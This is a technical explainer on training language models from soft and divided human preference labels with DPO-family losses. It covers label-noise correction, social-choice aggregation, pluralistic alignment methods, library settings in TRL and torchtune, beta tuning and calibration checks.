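A policy used to estimate which of its own training labels are wrong may reinforce its mistakes. If it wrongly learns that long answers are better, it will discount labels that favor shorter answers, which are the evidence that could correct it. Cho and colleagues tested for this risk by reversing 20% of labels at random. PLC-DPO gave the reversed labels an average "reversed" weight of 0.47 and the others 0.20. The AUROC for identifying the reversed labels was 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

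However, untouched labels were four times as common, so they received about 62% of the total "reversed" weight. Some of them were probably wrong in the original data. A separate reward model disagreed with 23% of UltraFeedback's labels, and PLC-DPO's weights predicted those disagreements with an AUROC of 0.78. But that reward model belongs to the same Skywork series as the judge in the main experiments, so the result is evidence that PLC-DPO's weights match the judge's preferences, not necessarily that they identify wrong labels.

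Early mistakes don't seem to become permanent. The first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training left the AUROC at 0.73 and raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%.

Random errors are an easy test, though, because they leave the overall pattern of preferences intact. Cho and colleagues also reversed labels on pairs they call hard, with much worse results:

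| Share of labels reversed | AUROC | Average "reversed" weight, reversed labels | Average "reversed" weight, other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

When 5% or 10% of the labels were reversed, PLC-DPO trusted the wrong labels more than the right ones, and at 20% it did not distinguish between them. The total "reversed" weight rose as Cho and colleagues reversed more labels, a result they emphasise, but up to 20% the method was correcting the wrong pairs. They acknowledge that the margin can be misleading when the policy and the reference model share a systematic error. Deliberate reversal, which Yang and colleagues study, is a further danger because an attacker can choose which labels to reverse.

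The same mechanism can discount the votes of people with unusual tastes. Suppose the policy has learned the majority's preferences and gives the majority's choice a margin of 2 on every pair. One annotator agrees with the majority on half the pairs and sincerely disagrees on the rest. If RE-PO starts this annotator at a reliability of 0.9, successive full updates lower it to 0.77, 0.63 and 0.56, and it keeps falling towards 0.5. At 0.5 the gradient weight is zero, so none of the annotator's votes affect training, including those that agree with the majority. If an annotator disagrees with the majority on more than half the pairs, their reliability falls below 0.5, and RE-PO starts to count their votes as votes for the answers they rejected.

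The policy's margin can show that a label is unusual, but not whether the annotator meant it. To help find out, a developer could take a sample of the labels that the method ranks highest for reversal and ask the same annotators again after a few days. A developer could also simulate annotators, 30% of whom consistently prefer long answers, and check whether the trained policy still predicts a 70 to 30 split.

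## What soft labels do when people want different things

Suppose 60% of people prefer y₁, 40% prefer y₂, and everyone would choose the same way if asked again. None of these choices is a mistake, so 0.6 is the correct label, and conservative DPO can fit it exactly. But a policy that predicts this split perfectly does not generate the two answers in a 60:40 ratio.

### From the vote to what the policy writes

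At the minimum of the soft cross-entropy loss, the margin m equals the log-odds of the label. Since m = βh, the policy's odds are

π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] × (p̂ / (1 − p̂))^(1/β)

If the reference model is equally likely to write either answer, the policy reproduces the vote when β = 1. When β = 0.1, the formula raises the vote's odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, so the policy writes y₁ about 58 times as often as y₂. The table gives the probability of y₁ given that the policy writes one of the two answers.

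| Votes for y₁ | Soft cross-entropy, β = 1 | Soft cross-entropy, β = 0.1 | Soft IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 62% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 73% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | 88% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | 95% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell derive the same power of 1/β for RLHF and DPO in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), and note that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.01, a 60 to 40 vote becomes odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

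Whether this is a fault depends on why people disagreed. If they share a taste and some clicked carelessly, the policy should nearly always write y₁. Slocum and colleagues accept that exaggerating the majority can help in this case, because it removes noise much as a majority vote does. If people have lasting differences in taste, the same policy almost never gives 40% of them the answer they prefer.

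Setting β to 1 is a poor remedy because it also keeps the policy close to the reference model. In an earlier example, the reference model produced y₂ about 148 times as often as y₁. With β = 1 and a 60 to 40 vote for y₁, the trained policy would still produce y₂ about 99 times as often as y₁.

Slocum and colleagues instead split the KL penalty into its two parts. One part rewards variety in the policy's answers (entropy), and the other charges for answers that the reference model finds improbable (cross-entropy). Each gets its own setting:

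maximise: average reward + α × entropy(π) − β × cross-entropy(π, π_ref)

For two answers, the best policy's odds are

(reference odds)^(β/α) × (p̂ / (1 − p̂))^(1/α)

When α = β, this is ordinary RLHF. When α = 1, the vote keeps its proportions, and a small β weakens the reference model's influence. At β = 0.1, odds of 148 to 1 under the reference model shrink to 1.65 to 1.

They trained Mistral-7B this way on Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations and report more varied answers, with less loss of quality than sampling from a DPO model at a higher temperature. In their sample stories, DPO at a temperature of 1.4 sometimes produced fragments of code and non-words. Their method also lost quality at large values of α, and the best results came from values between β and 1. One setting they show, α = 2β, turns a 60 to 40 vote into odds of 7.6 to 1 when β is 0.1, which is much milder than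 58 to 1 but still far from the vote's own 1.5 to 1.

### When no single score fits the votes

With three or more answers, the fit itself can fail. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A developer who compares all three pairs equally often, with exact vote shares, gets this result from a Bradley-Terry model:

| Pair | Share who prefer the first | Bradley-Terry prediction |
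|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that is equally likely to write A or B, the policy would write B about 21 times as often as A.

This happens because the slope of the loss is zero at its minimum, which requires each answer's predicted wins to add up to its actual wins. These are 1.2 for A (0.6 + 0.6), 1.4 for B (0.4 + 1) and 0.4 for C. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the scores rank the answers by their actual wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this holds in general when all pairs are equally likely to be compared. Ranking candidates by their average share of wins is an old voting rule called the Borda count. IPO also follows this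 rule, since its reward is the probability of beating a random opponent. On these votes, soft IPO favours B over A by about 1.9 to 1 at β = 0.1.

The result therefore depends on which pairs the developer collects. If comparisons of A with B are more than twice as common as those of each other pair, the Bradley-Terry model puts A first, even if nobody's preferences have changed. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* tested how often this could happen with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from Pew surveys and treating the survey options as the answers. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling from some options to others was enough to change the ranking.

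B is a defensible choice here because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. A is the Condorcet winner, the answer that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Voting theorists have long disagreed about whether a Condorcet winner should win over a broadly acceptable candidate. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) compares the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists, and finds that neither is better for average welfare in every case.

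A compromise can also be the worse choice. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. DPO favours medium summaries, although long and short ones each have a higher average reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like A pretend to prefer C to B, B's total drops from 1.4 to 0.8, and A comes first.

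### Votes count heads, not intensity

A vote share gives equal weight to people who barely care about the answer and people to whom it matters a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 0.1 units of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 1 unit, showing it raises the average benefit by 0.12 units, even though the vote is 80 to 20 against.

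They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. The learned ranking is correct if people's differences amount to random noise of the same kind for every answer, but the Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition.

Votes partly reflect how strongly people hold their preferences. Suppose each person follows a separate Bradley-Terry model, choosing y₁ with probability σ(λ × difference in benefit), where benefits run from 0 to 1 and λ measures how sharply people choose. People with weak preferences then vote almost at random, so their votes partly cancel out. But the logistic function σ flattens for strong preferences, so votes understate them. For example, suppose λ = 5, and 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from answer A and 0 from B, while the other 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from B. The vote splits 50 to 50, although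 A's average benefit is 0.20 and B's is 0.08.

### Separate models for hidden groups

One way to handle a population with different preferences is to train more than one model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes EM-DPO, a method by Chidambaram and colleagues that learns both the mix of preference types in a population and a policy for each type.

It uses expectation-maximisation. The expectation step estimates which type each annotator belongs to:

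P(annotator is type k) ∝ (share of type k) × (product of the predicted preferences that policy k gives to the annotator's choices)

The maximisation step trains each policy with the DPO loss on everyone's votes, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose the two types are equally common, one policy predicts that people choose the longer answer 80% of the time, and the other predicts 20%. If an annotator chose the longer answer in four of five comparisons, the odds are 64 to 1 that they belong to the first type. After a single vote for the longer answer, the odds are only 4 to 1.

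The method therefore needs several votes from each person and a record of who cast each vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports Chidambaram and colleagues' finding that comparisons of two answers can fail to identify the types, and that choices among three can help. The survey also cautions that dividing people into groups doesn't by itself solve the problems of aggregation. Each group's policy still follows the Borda count among the people assigned to it.

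*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* keeps a single policy but aims it at the average reward across types. If half of people have a reward difference of 2 in favour of y₁ and the other half have no preference, the average is 1. The vote is 69 to 31, and DPO would settle at a margin of 0.80. The proposed correction replaces the predicted preference σ(m) with

σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) × V

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function and V is the variance of the reward difference between people. In this example V = 1, and a margin of 1 now predicts a vote of 68.6%, almost exactly right. Estimating V takes only pairs of votes by the same person.

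The corrected formula is an approximation for modest disagreement, and it is least reliable when people are most divided. If the two halves have reward differences of 4 and −2, the average is still 1 and the vote is 55 to 45, but the formula predicts 32%.

If one member of every type labels every pair, there is an exact loss, which applies −log σ(n × m) to only the pairs on which all n types agree. This works because the odds of everyone choosing y₁ rather than everyone choosing y₂ are e raised to the sum of the types' reward differences. For two types with differences of 4 and −2, the odds are e², so n × m is 2 and m is 1, the correct average. But the two types agree on only 13% of such pairs, and the loss discards the rest. The paper proves that with more than three types, every loss of this kind that finds the right policy must discard every pair on which the types disagree, meaning every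 pair with a soft label between 0 and 1.

In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, the exact loss raised the policy's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. The simulation redrew votes on each pair until all three types agreed, so the result doesn't reflect the method's main drawback, which is losing pairs when the types disagree. A less wasteful approach is to train a reward model for each type, relabel the data with their average score and then run DPO.

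### Protecting the worst-off group

An average can still leave a small group badly served. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves an impossibility result for aligning a model to diverse preferences with one reward, and proposes to maximise the reward of whichever group does worst:

maximise: (lowest average reward of any group) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

If each group gets a reward of 1 from its preferred answer and 0 from the other, the best policy produces both answers equally often. This holds whether the groups are 60% and 40% of the population or 99% and 1%, because the formula doesn't include their sizes. The experiments test sentiment and conciseness with GPT-2 and include a larger test with Tulu2-7B.

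Comparing groups in this way requires more than preference data. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so adding 1 to all of a group's scores fits the votes equally well. Doing so can change which group counts as worst off, though not which policy maximises the average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* rules out the max-min objective for this reason. A developer can still use that objective after fixing a zero point, for example by measuring each group's gain over the reference model's answers, but the choice of zero point is a judgement about fairness that can't be derived from the votes.

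Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a version that needs no groups. Their reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, as Zhang and colleagues' model does, but then judges the answer by a low quantile of that distribution instead of the mean. This penalises an answer that some people would score very low, even if most would like it. They trained the model on Anthropic's conversations, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. One version of the new model did so 13.4% of the time when it judged answers by the lowest 1% of the distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

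However, the spread of scores is partly an assumption, because the loss treats people's scores for the two answers as independent, and anonymous votes can't confirm that they are.

### A set of reward models that votes like the population

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use vote shares without trying to identify anyone. They train several reward models, give each a weight, and let each cast its whole weight for the answer it scores higher. The set is calibrated if the weights on y₁'s side match the share of people who prefer y₁. The error to minimise is the average of

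(total weight of the reward models that prefer y₁ − p̂)²

For the three answers above, two reward models together match all three votes, which no single score per answer could do. One ranks the answers A, B, C and has weight 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has weight 0.4. Each reward model then trains its own policy. Picking a policy at random according to these weights reproduces the 60 to 40 split between A and B, even if β is 0.1 and each policy almost always gives its top-ranked answer.

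Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a set whose size is proportional to 1/ε can reduce the error to ε. Their practical method adds one model at a time. The first model learns to predict the vote shares, and each later one learns the remaining error. The method readjusts the weights after every addition.

The experiments used sets of eight models built from Llama-3-8B on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Two to four models were enough to achieve a lower error than any single reward function could if it put all its weight on one answer.

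A single reward function that always sides with the majority is easy to beat. On a 60 to 40 pair its error is 0.16, while predicting 50% gives an error of only 0.01. Across a dataset, predicting 50% for every pair gives a lower error whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average is 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2. An equally weighted pair of a reward function and its exact opposite predicts 50% every time, so it would also beat the single function on both datasets. A comparison with one ordinary reward model's predicted probabilities would be more informative. Halpern and colleagues show, however, that the models in each set rank new answers differently, so the sets contain more than copies of one model.

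The set can match every pair and still contain the wrong opinions. If half of people rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. But people's favourites are A and C in the first population, and B and C in the second. To tell the two populations apart, a developer would have to ask people for their favourite among all three.

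Pairwise votes do limit the possible groups. The share of people whose favourite is a given answer can't exceed that answer's lowest vote share against any rival. In the earlier example, A can be the favourite of at most 60% of people, B of at most 40% and C of nobody. These limits add up to 100%, so the shares must be exactly 60%, 40% and 0%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses comparisons to infer which population shares are feasible and trains a policy to match them, with a setting that shifts the policy towards the Condorcet winner.

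### Training on preference probabilities directly

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) drops the single score altogether. A preference model reads both answers and predicts the probability that people prefer the first, so it can represent A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The policy then plays a game against an opponent:

choose π to maximise the lowest value, over all opponents π′, of the average of P(y beats y′) − P(y′ beats y)

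where y comes from π and y′ from π′. In practice both sides also pay a KL penalty. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) describes the solution as a policy that people prefer to any other, though against some opponents it may only tie.

Without the penalty, Nash learning's solution for the three answers is always to write A, because a majority prefers A to each of the others. This gives 40% of people the answer they like least, whereas DPO favored the compromise. The solution mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others. For example, if three equal groups rank the answers A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, the model writes each answer a third of the time.

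Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average benefit each method can lose. Distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average that the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited votes. They assume that each person follows a separate Bradley-Terry model with the sharpness λ from above (they write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty). If each person votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

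(λ/2) × (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

This is 1.08 at λ = 1, 2.5 at λ = 5 and 5 at λ = 10. The proof uses populations like the one in which 20% of people care a lot about A. If there are many answers like B and every vote splits evenly, no method can find A except by luck.

Nash learning achieves this bound exactly, with or without a limit on KL divergence. RLHF and DPO do worse. Without a KL limit, their distortion is at least about λ for large λ and at most the square of the bound. With a limit, it can grow exponentially with λ.

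The exponential case arises when most comparisons in the training data involve one answer that the reference model almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the rest, and the KL limit then forces the policy to choose between two answers whose scores are wrong. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared answers come from the reference model itself, as they often do. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) examines the mismatch between the compared answers and the reference model's own for RLHF with clipped rewards, and its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The safest reading for a developer who uses DPO is that compared answers should resemble what the model writes.

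The guarantee for Nash learning covers the population as a whole, so a subgroup can still do badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends it to every group on a list drawn up in advance, even if the groups overlap. The method keeps a separate mix of answers for each group and serves each user a weighted blend of the mixes for that user's groups. After each vote, it updates the mixes and weights of all the voter's groups. One vote per person is enough, but the system has to know which groups each person belongs to during both training and use.

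They tested it on two sets of ratings. In the first, 3,369 people rated four coffees, and votes were simulated from their ratings. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group, where 1 means that the group does as well as it would with its own best fixed mix.

| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
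|---|---|---|
| Mix for each user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one mix for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| All options equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the coffees, serving all four equally often was better for the worst-served group than learning what the whole population liked. Giving each answer about the sky equally often did so badly partly because two of the answers were false. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data. Both tests involve picking from a short list, so neither shows that the method works for a language model that writes its own answers.

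### Which answer a divided public should get

These methods differ partly because they are designed for different goals. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* favours the average reward, but calls the choice of how to combine people's preferences a social and policy question. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point mathematically. It treats maximising average benefit, limiting harm and resisting strategic voting as different goals over the same set of possible outcomes.

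For a 60 to 40 split with two answers, the main options compare as follows.

| Approach | People who get the answer they prefer | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 60% | Which answer most people prefer |
| Answer in proportion | 52% | The vote share, and that it reflects taste and not error |
| Personalise | As many as the system guesses correctly | Several votes per person or their groups, and something about each user |
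| Ask the user | Nearly everyone, after an extra question | Which prompts divide people, and on what |

Following the majority pleases the most people if the system knows nothing about the user. It also needs the least data, and careless votes affect it little. But the same people may be in the minority on question after question, and then they lose every time. The vote also doesn't measure how much they lose.

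A model that gives each answer in proportion to its support still gives minority answers some of the time. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how best to reduce income inequality in which 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage. A model that gives this answer to millions of people 99% of the time could entrench the majority's view. But proportional sampling pleases fewer people than majority rule: if people split 60/40, users get the answer they prefer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) instead of 60%. Each user's answer is also chosen at random, which makes no sense for questions of fact. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes training a policy to match the preferences in its reward model, but only where there is no single correct answer.

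A single answer can also present several views. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement can mean that several answers are valid, and that even a method designed for diversity isn't plural if it ends by selecting one of them. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing the user a range of answers from their set of policies, or combining those answers into one. They think that on highly contested subjects, a neutral answer is often safer than one that mirrors the population. Combining views in one answer works better for opinions than for style, since an answer can't be both two sentences long and detailed.

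Personalising beats majority rule on this pair only if the system guesses the user's preference correctly more than 60% of the time. Halpern and colleagues note that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, so guessing that accurately from demographic data may be hard. They also warn that tailoring answers closely to each person can reinforce biases and create echo chambers, which is one reason they keep the set of policies small. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* adds that one policy for everyone may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

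Asking users what they want is the most direct solution when the choice is simple, such as between a short answer and one that includes the physics. It suits vague prompts best. But a model that asks too often wastes people's time, and the detectors of divisive pairs that Zhang and colleagues tested were often wrong. A model also won't learn to ask from ordinary preference data if every pair consists of two finished answers, so the developer has to include clarifying questions among the answers that annotators compare.

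All four options also depend on whose votes the developer collects. If the people who prefer y₁ make up 60% of annotators but only 45% of users, most users prefer y₂. A developer can correct the label by reweighting the votes, but only if the dataset records which group each annotator belongs to. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* argues that the weights given to different groups should be decided democratically, for example by a deliberative council with expert advice.

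## Choosing settings and checking the trained model

After deciding whose votes count and estimating the labels, a developer can plot a histogram of p̂, with the favoured answer listed first, to see whether the choice of soft loss matters much. If nearly every label is 0.95, the gradient weight at the start of training is 0.50 with DPO and 0.45 with both conservative and geometric DPO. At a margin of 2, the weight is 0.12 with DPO, 0.07 with conservative DPO and 0.13 with geometric DPO. The losses differ substantially only as margins approach 2.94, where conservative DPO stops increasing the margin.

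If a model judge supplied the labels, a cluster near 1 probably reflects the judge's overconfidence, and the developer should calibrate the labels first. If the labels stay near 1 after calibration, changing the pairs will probably help more than changing the loss. When *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* replaced the original harmless-conversation pairs with more evenly matched ones, the win rate against GPT-4 rose by 10 points for geometric DPO and by 8 even for plain DPO, which used only hard labels.

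The opposite problem occurs when most labels are near 0.5. At p̂ = 0.55, soft cross-entropy starts at 0.693 and can fall only to 0.688, so the loss curve is nearly flat even when training succeeds.

### A loss that takes a label for each pair

The function below returns either the fitting loss (soft cross-entropy, as in conservative DPO) or the weighted loss, which multiplies the DPO loss by the strength of the preference. Each log-probability is the sum of the token log-probabilities in one answer.

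```
def pair_loss(logp1, logp2, ref1, ref2, p, beta, kind):
    h = (logp1 - ref1) - (logp2 - ref2)
    m = beta * h
    if kind == "fit":
        return -p * logsigmoid(m) - (1 - p) * logsigmoid(-m)
    if kind == "weight":
        c = 2 * p - 1
        return -abs(c) * logsigmoid(sign(c) * m)
```

The training loop averages the result over a batch. For geometric DPO, the last line becomes `-logsigmoid(c * m)`.

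A few tests catch most mistakes. With p = 1, both versions should give the DPO loss. Swapping the two answers and replacing p with 1 − p should change nothing. At p = 0.7 and m = 0.847, the fitting loss should be 0.611 with a slope of zero, and the weighted loss should be 0.143.

The fitting loss is the natural first choice when p̂ estimates a share of votes, because it uses the size of the label. The weighted loss makes more sense when the labels show only which pairs are clearer, as with uncalibrated grades. The weighted loss has no finite target, so the developer has to decide when to stop training.

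### What the libraries compute

TRL is a widely used library for this kind of training. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, from around version 1.10, describes records with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, but no column for a soft label. The `label_smoothing` setting is one number for the whole run. With the loss type "robust", it is the flip rate in robust DPO. EXO, a different loss, also uses this setting, with a recommended value of 0.001.

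The documented meaning of this setting has changed. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* said to set it above zero for conservative DPO. The newer page lists only robust DPO and EXO, so someone following an old tutorial may get plain DPO without noticing. Switching to the "robust" loss would be worse, because it exaggerates each recorded preference, while conservative DPO softens it.

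Plain DPO, conservative DPO and the robust loss all equal 0.693 when the margin is zero, so the loss at the first step can't be used to tell them apart. At a margin of 2 and a preference setting of 0.1, conservative DPO gives 0.327, plain DPO gives 0.127 and the robust loss is negative. The configuration also contains `label_smoothing_factor`, a general training option that smooths next-token targets and is easy to confuse with the preference setting.

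PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo* computes conservative DPO, again with the same smoothing value for every pair. Its formula is applied to each pair separately, so replacing that value with a list of each pair's 1 − p̂ gives the fitting loss above.

The documented way to do this in TRL is to write a modified trainer. Hugging Face's *Training customization* explains how to override the `compute_loss` method and supply a custom collator, the function that assembles a batch. The example there calculates h under the name `delta`, and the developer only has to change the line that turns it into a loss. Each batch lists all the chosen answers and then all the rejected ones, so there should be half as many labels as answers. `remove_unused_columns` is on by default and may drop the label column before it reaches the loss.

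A developer can also avoid writing code by repeating records. A label of 0.7 becomes seven records that prefer y₁ and three that prefer y₂, which takes ten times the computation. A smoothed label of 0.67 needs only three records, two for y₁ and one for y₂.

Several other settings can undo the effect of a soft label:

- TRL cuts each sequence at 1,024 tokens by default and keeps the beginning. Where people disagree about length, this can remove part of the longer answer they were judging.
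- The default is three passes over the data, which gives a large model more opportunity to memorise labels than one pass does.
- `sync_ref_model`, which is off by default, moves the reference model towards the policy every 512 steps. If log-probabilities moved in proportion to the parameters, a pair that had reached h = 8.47 would drop to about 3.4, and training would then add another 5. The label would no longer set a fixed limit.
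- The older documentation says that TRL's IPO loss averages log-probabilities over tokens, while DPO sums them. With two answers of 200 tokens each, β = 0.1 would then correspond to a summed target of 1,000 instead of 5. Matching the usual target would take β = 20.

### Tuning β for each loss

Comparing losses at the same β can be misleading, because β affects each loss differently. For a label of 0.7 and β = 0.1, the table shows the size of the first update (β times the gradient weight) and the log-ratio difference at which the gradient weight has fallen to a quarter of its starting value.

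| Loss | First update | h at a quarter of the starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard label | 0.05 | 19 |
| DPO multiplied by 2p̂ − 1 | 0.02 | 19 |
| Geometric DPO | 0.02 | 49 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.02 | 6 |

The last three losses start with identical updates, but geometric DPO is still pushing the responses apart at eight times the distance where conservative DPO stops. If every label were 0.7, multiplying the loss by 2p̂ − 1 would be like lowering the learning rate, except that optimisers such as AdamW, TRL's default, would cancel most of the effect.

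Furuta and colleagues describe geometric averaging as using a smaller effective β, equal to β times the average of 2p̂ − 1. If the labels average 0.7, a β of 0.1 has an effective value of 0.04, and β must be raised to 0.25 for an effective value of 0.1. This helps explain why geometric DPO did best at β = 0.3 in their search and DPO at 0.1. But raising β this way is an exact correction only when all the labels are equal. At β = 0.25, a pair labelled 0.55 has an effective β of 0.025 and one labelled 0.95 has 0.225, so the formula gives only a starting point for a search.

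Lambert points out that the dataset and β determine how far DPO's solution is from the reference model, whereas online reinforcement learning applies its KL penalty to fresh samples throughout training. The developer therefore has to try several values of β, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Every loss should get the same number of runs, and the range of β should be wide enough that results get worse at both ends.

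After each run, the developer measures the KL divergence on a few hundred held-out prompts. The policy writes an answer to each prompt, and the developer sums log π − log π_ref over the tokens of each answer, then averages the sums. Chen and colleagues used 256 samples. TRL's logged rewards can't replace this measurement, because they are computed on the dataset's answers, not the policy's own. A policy can make both dataset answers less probable, so that both rewards are negative, while its KL divergence is large and positive.

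Plotting win rate against KL divergence gives one curve for each loss. Suppose loss A wins 62% of comparisons at a divergence of 10 and loss B wins 66% at 25. If A reaches 67% at 25 with a smaller β, A is the better loss at that divergence, despite its lower win rate at 10. Answer length should appear with the plot, since longer answers accumulate more divergence for the same change per token.

Comparing fifteen or twenty runs means judging many outputs. Chen and colleagues used PairRM, an inexpensive reward model, to judge their summaries after finding that it agreed well with GPT-4. The developer should choose β on one set of prompts and report results on another, because the best of twenty noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Lambert thinks the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. If so, it is better to use a small budget to search thoroughly over β with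 one or two losses than to try six losses once each.

### How well a perfect model could score

Results on held-out pairs need to be compared with the best achievable scores. If 70% of people prefer y₁, a model that predicts this share exactly will match only 70% of single votes on average, and its cross-entropy will average 0.611. For a test set made up half of such pairs and half of 90 to 10 pairs, the best achievable accuracy is 80% and the best cross-entropy is 0.468, so an accuracy of 78% would be close to the limit.

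Scoring against majority verdicts raises the best possible accuracy, but not to 100%, because a small panel sometimes picks the less popular answer. If 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% prefer the other, the best possible accuracy is 78% against the majority of three votes. It is 95% against the majority of ten, leaving out panels that split evenly.

Vote shares from small panels also make the estimated cross-entropy floor too low. With ten votes on each 70 to 30 pair, the floor calculated from the observed shares averages 0.56 instead of 0.611. A perfect model's loss would be about 0.05 above that floor on average, and a developer might keep training to close a gap caused only by sampling error.

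### Reading the calibration plot

To see whether the policy's predictions match the votes, the developer sorts held-out pairs into groups by the predicted preference q, after putting the answers in random order. The plot shows the average q of each group on the horizontal axis and the share of votes for the first answer on the vertical axis. A calibrated policy's points lie on the diagonal. Suppose the upper half of the plot gives these figures:

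| Average predicted preference | Share of votes for the first answer |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 |

The points rise more slowly than the diagonal, so the policy is overconfident. In log-odds, every prediction is 2.5 times too large, and dividing the margins by 2.5 would correct all three. A curve steeper than the diagonal would mean the policy is underconfident.

Dividing the margins changes the predictions but not the text that the policy writes. A policy trained at β = 0.1 whose margins are 2.5 times too large generates text as a calibrated policy with β = 0.04 would. This is a fault only if the developer wanted a policy closer to the reference model.

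This reading applies directly only to the fitting loss. Soft IPO is designed to keep q below 0.62, and the weighted losses let margins grow throughout training. For these other losses, the developer can first fit one temperature on separate pairs, then check whether the corrected points lie on the diagonal.

When the two answers in each pair are in random order, the plot can hide a bias towards long answers, because the errors in pairs with the longer answer first cancel those in pairs with it second. Redrawing the plot with the longer answer always first makes the bias visible. If the points then lie below the diagonal throughout, people choose the longer answer less often than the policy predicts.

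Single votes on many pairs are enough to draw the plot, but checking whether the policy distinguishes pairs with different vote splits requires many votes per pair. In a group with an average q of 0.7 and ten votes per pair, the observed vote shares would have a standard deviation of about 0.14 if every pair had a true 70 to 30 split. An observed standard deviation of 0.30 would mean that the true shares vary by about 0.28, so the group mixes near-unanimous pairs with evenly split ones that the policy can't distinguish.

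### Margins on ties

The margin should stay near zero on pairs that people called equal. The developer should track the average absolute margin separately for ties and clear pairs, because large positive and negative margins would cancel in an ordinary average. If it grows equally in both groups, the policy is learning to separate answers whether or not people prefer one of them.

The sign is informative once the developer orders the two answers in each pair by some feature, such as length. If the policy favours the longer answer in 150 of 200 tied pairs, the result is seven standard errors from an even split, and the policy has almost certainly learned a preference for length that these annotators don't share.

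TRL's `rewards/margins` averages over all pairs. With the fitting loss, the average margin for each group of pairs with similar labels should settle near the log-odds of those labels, which is 0.85 for labels of 0.7 and 2.20 for labels of 0.9. An overall average of 1.5 could mean that both groups are right or that one is far too high and the other far too low.

### Why good predictions can come with poor answers

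A model can become better at predicting preferences without writing better answers. A 2025 method from Xu and colleagues improved a small model's preference accuracy but not its win rate. In the geometric-averaging experiments, the model trained using conservative DPO with an untuned β predicted preferences best but wrote the worst plans.

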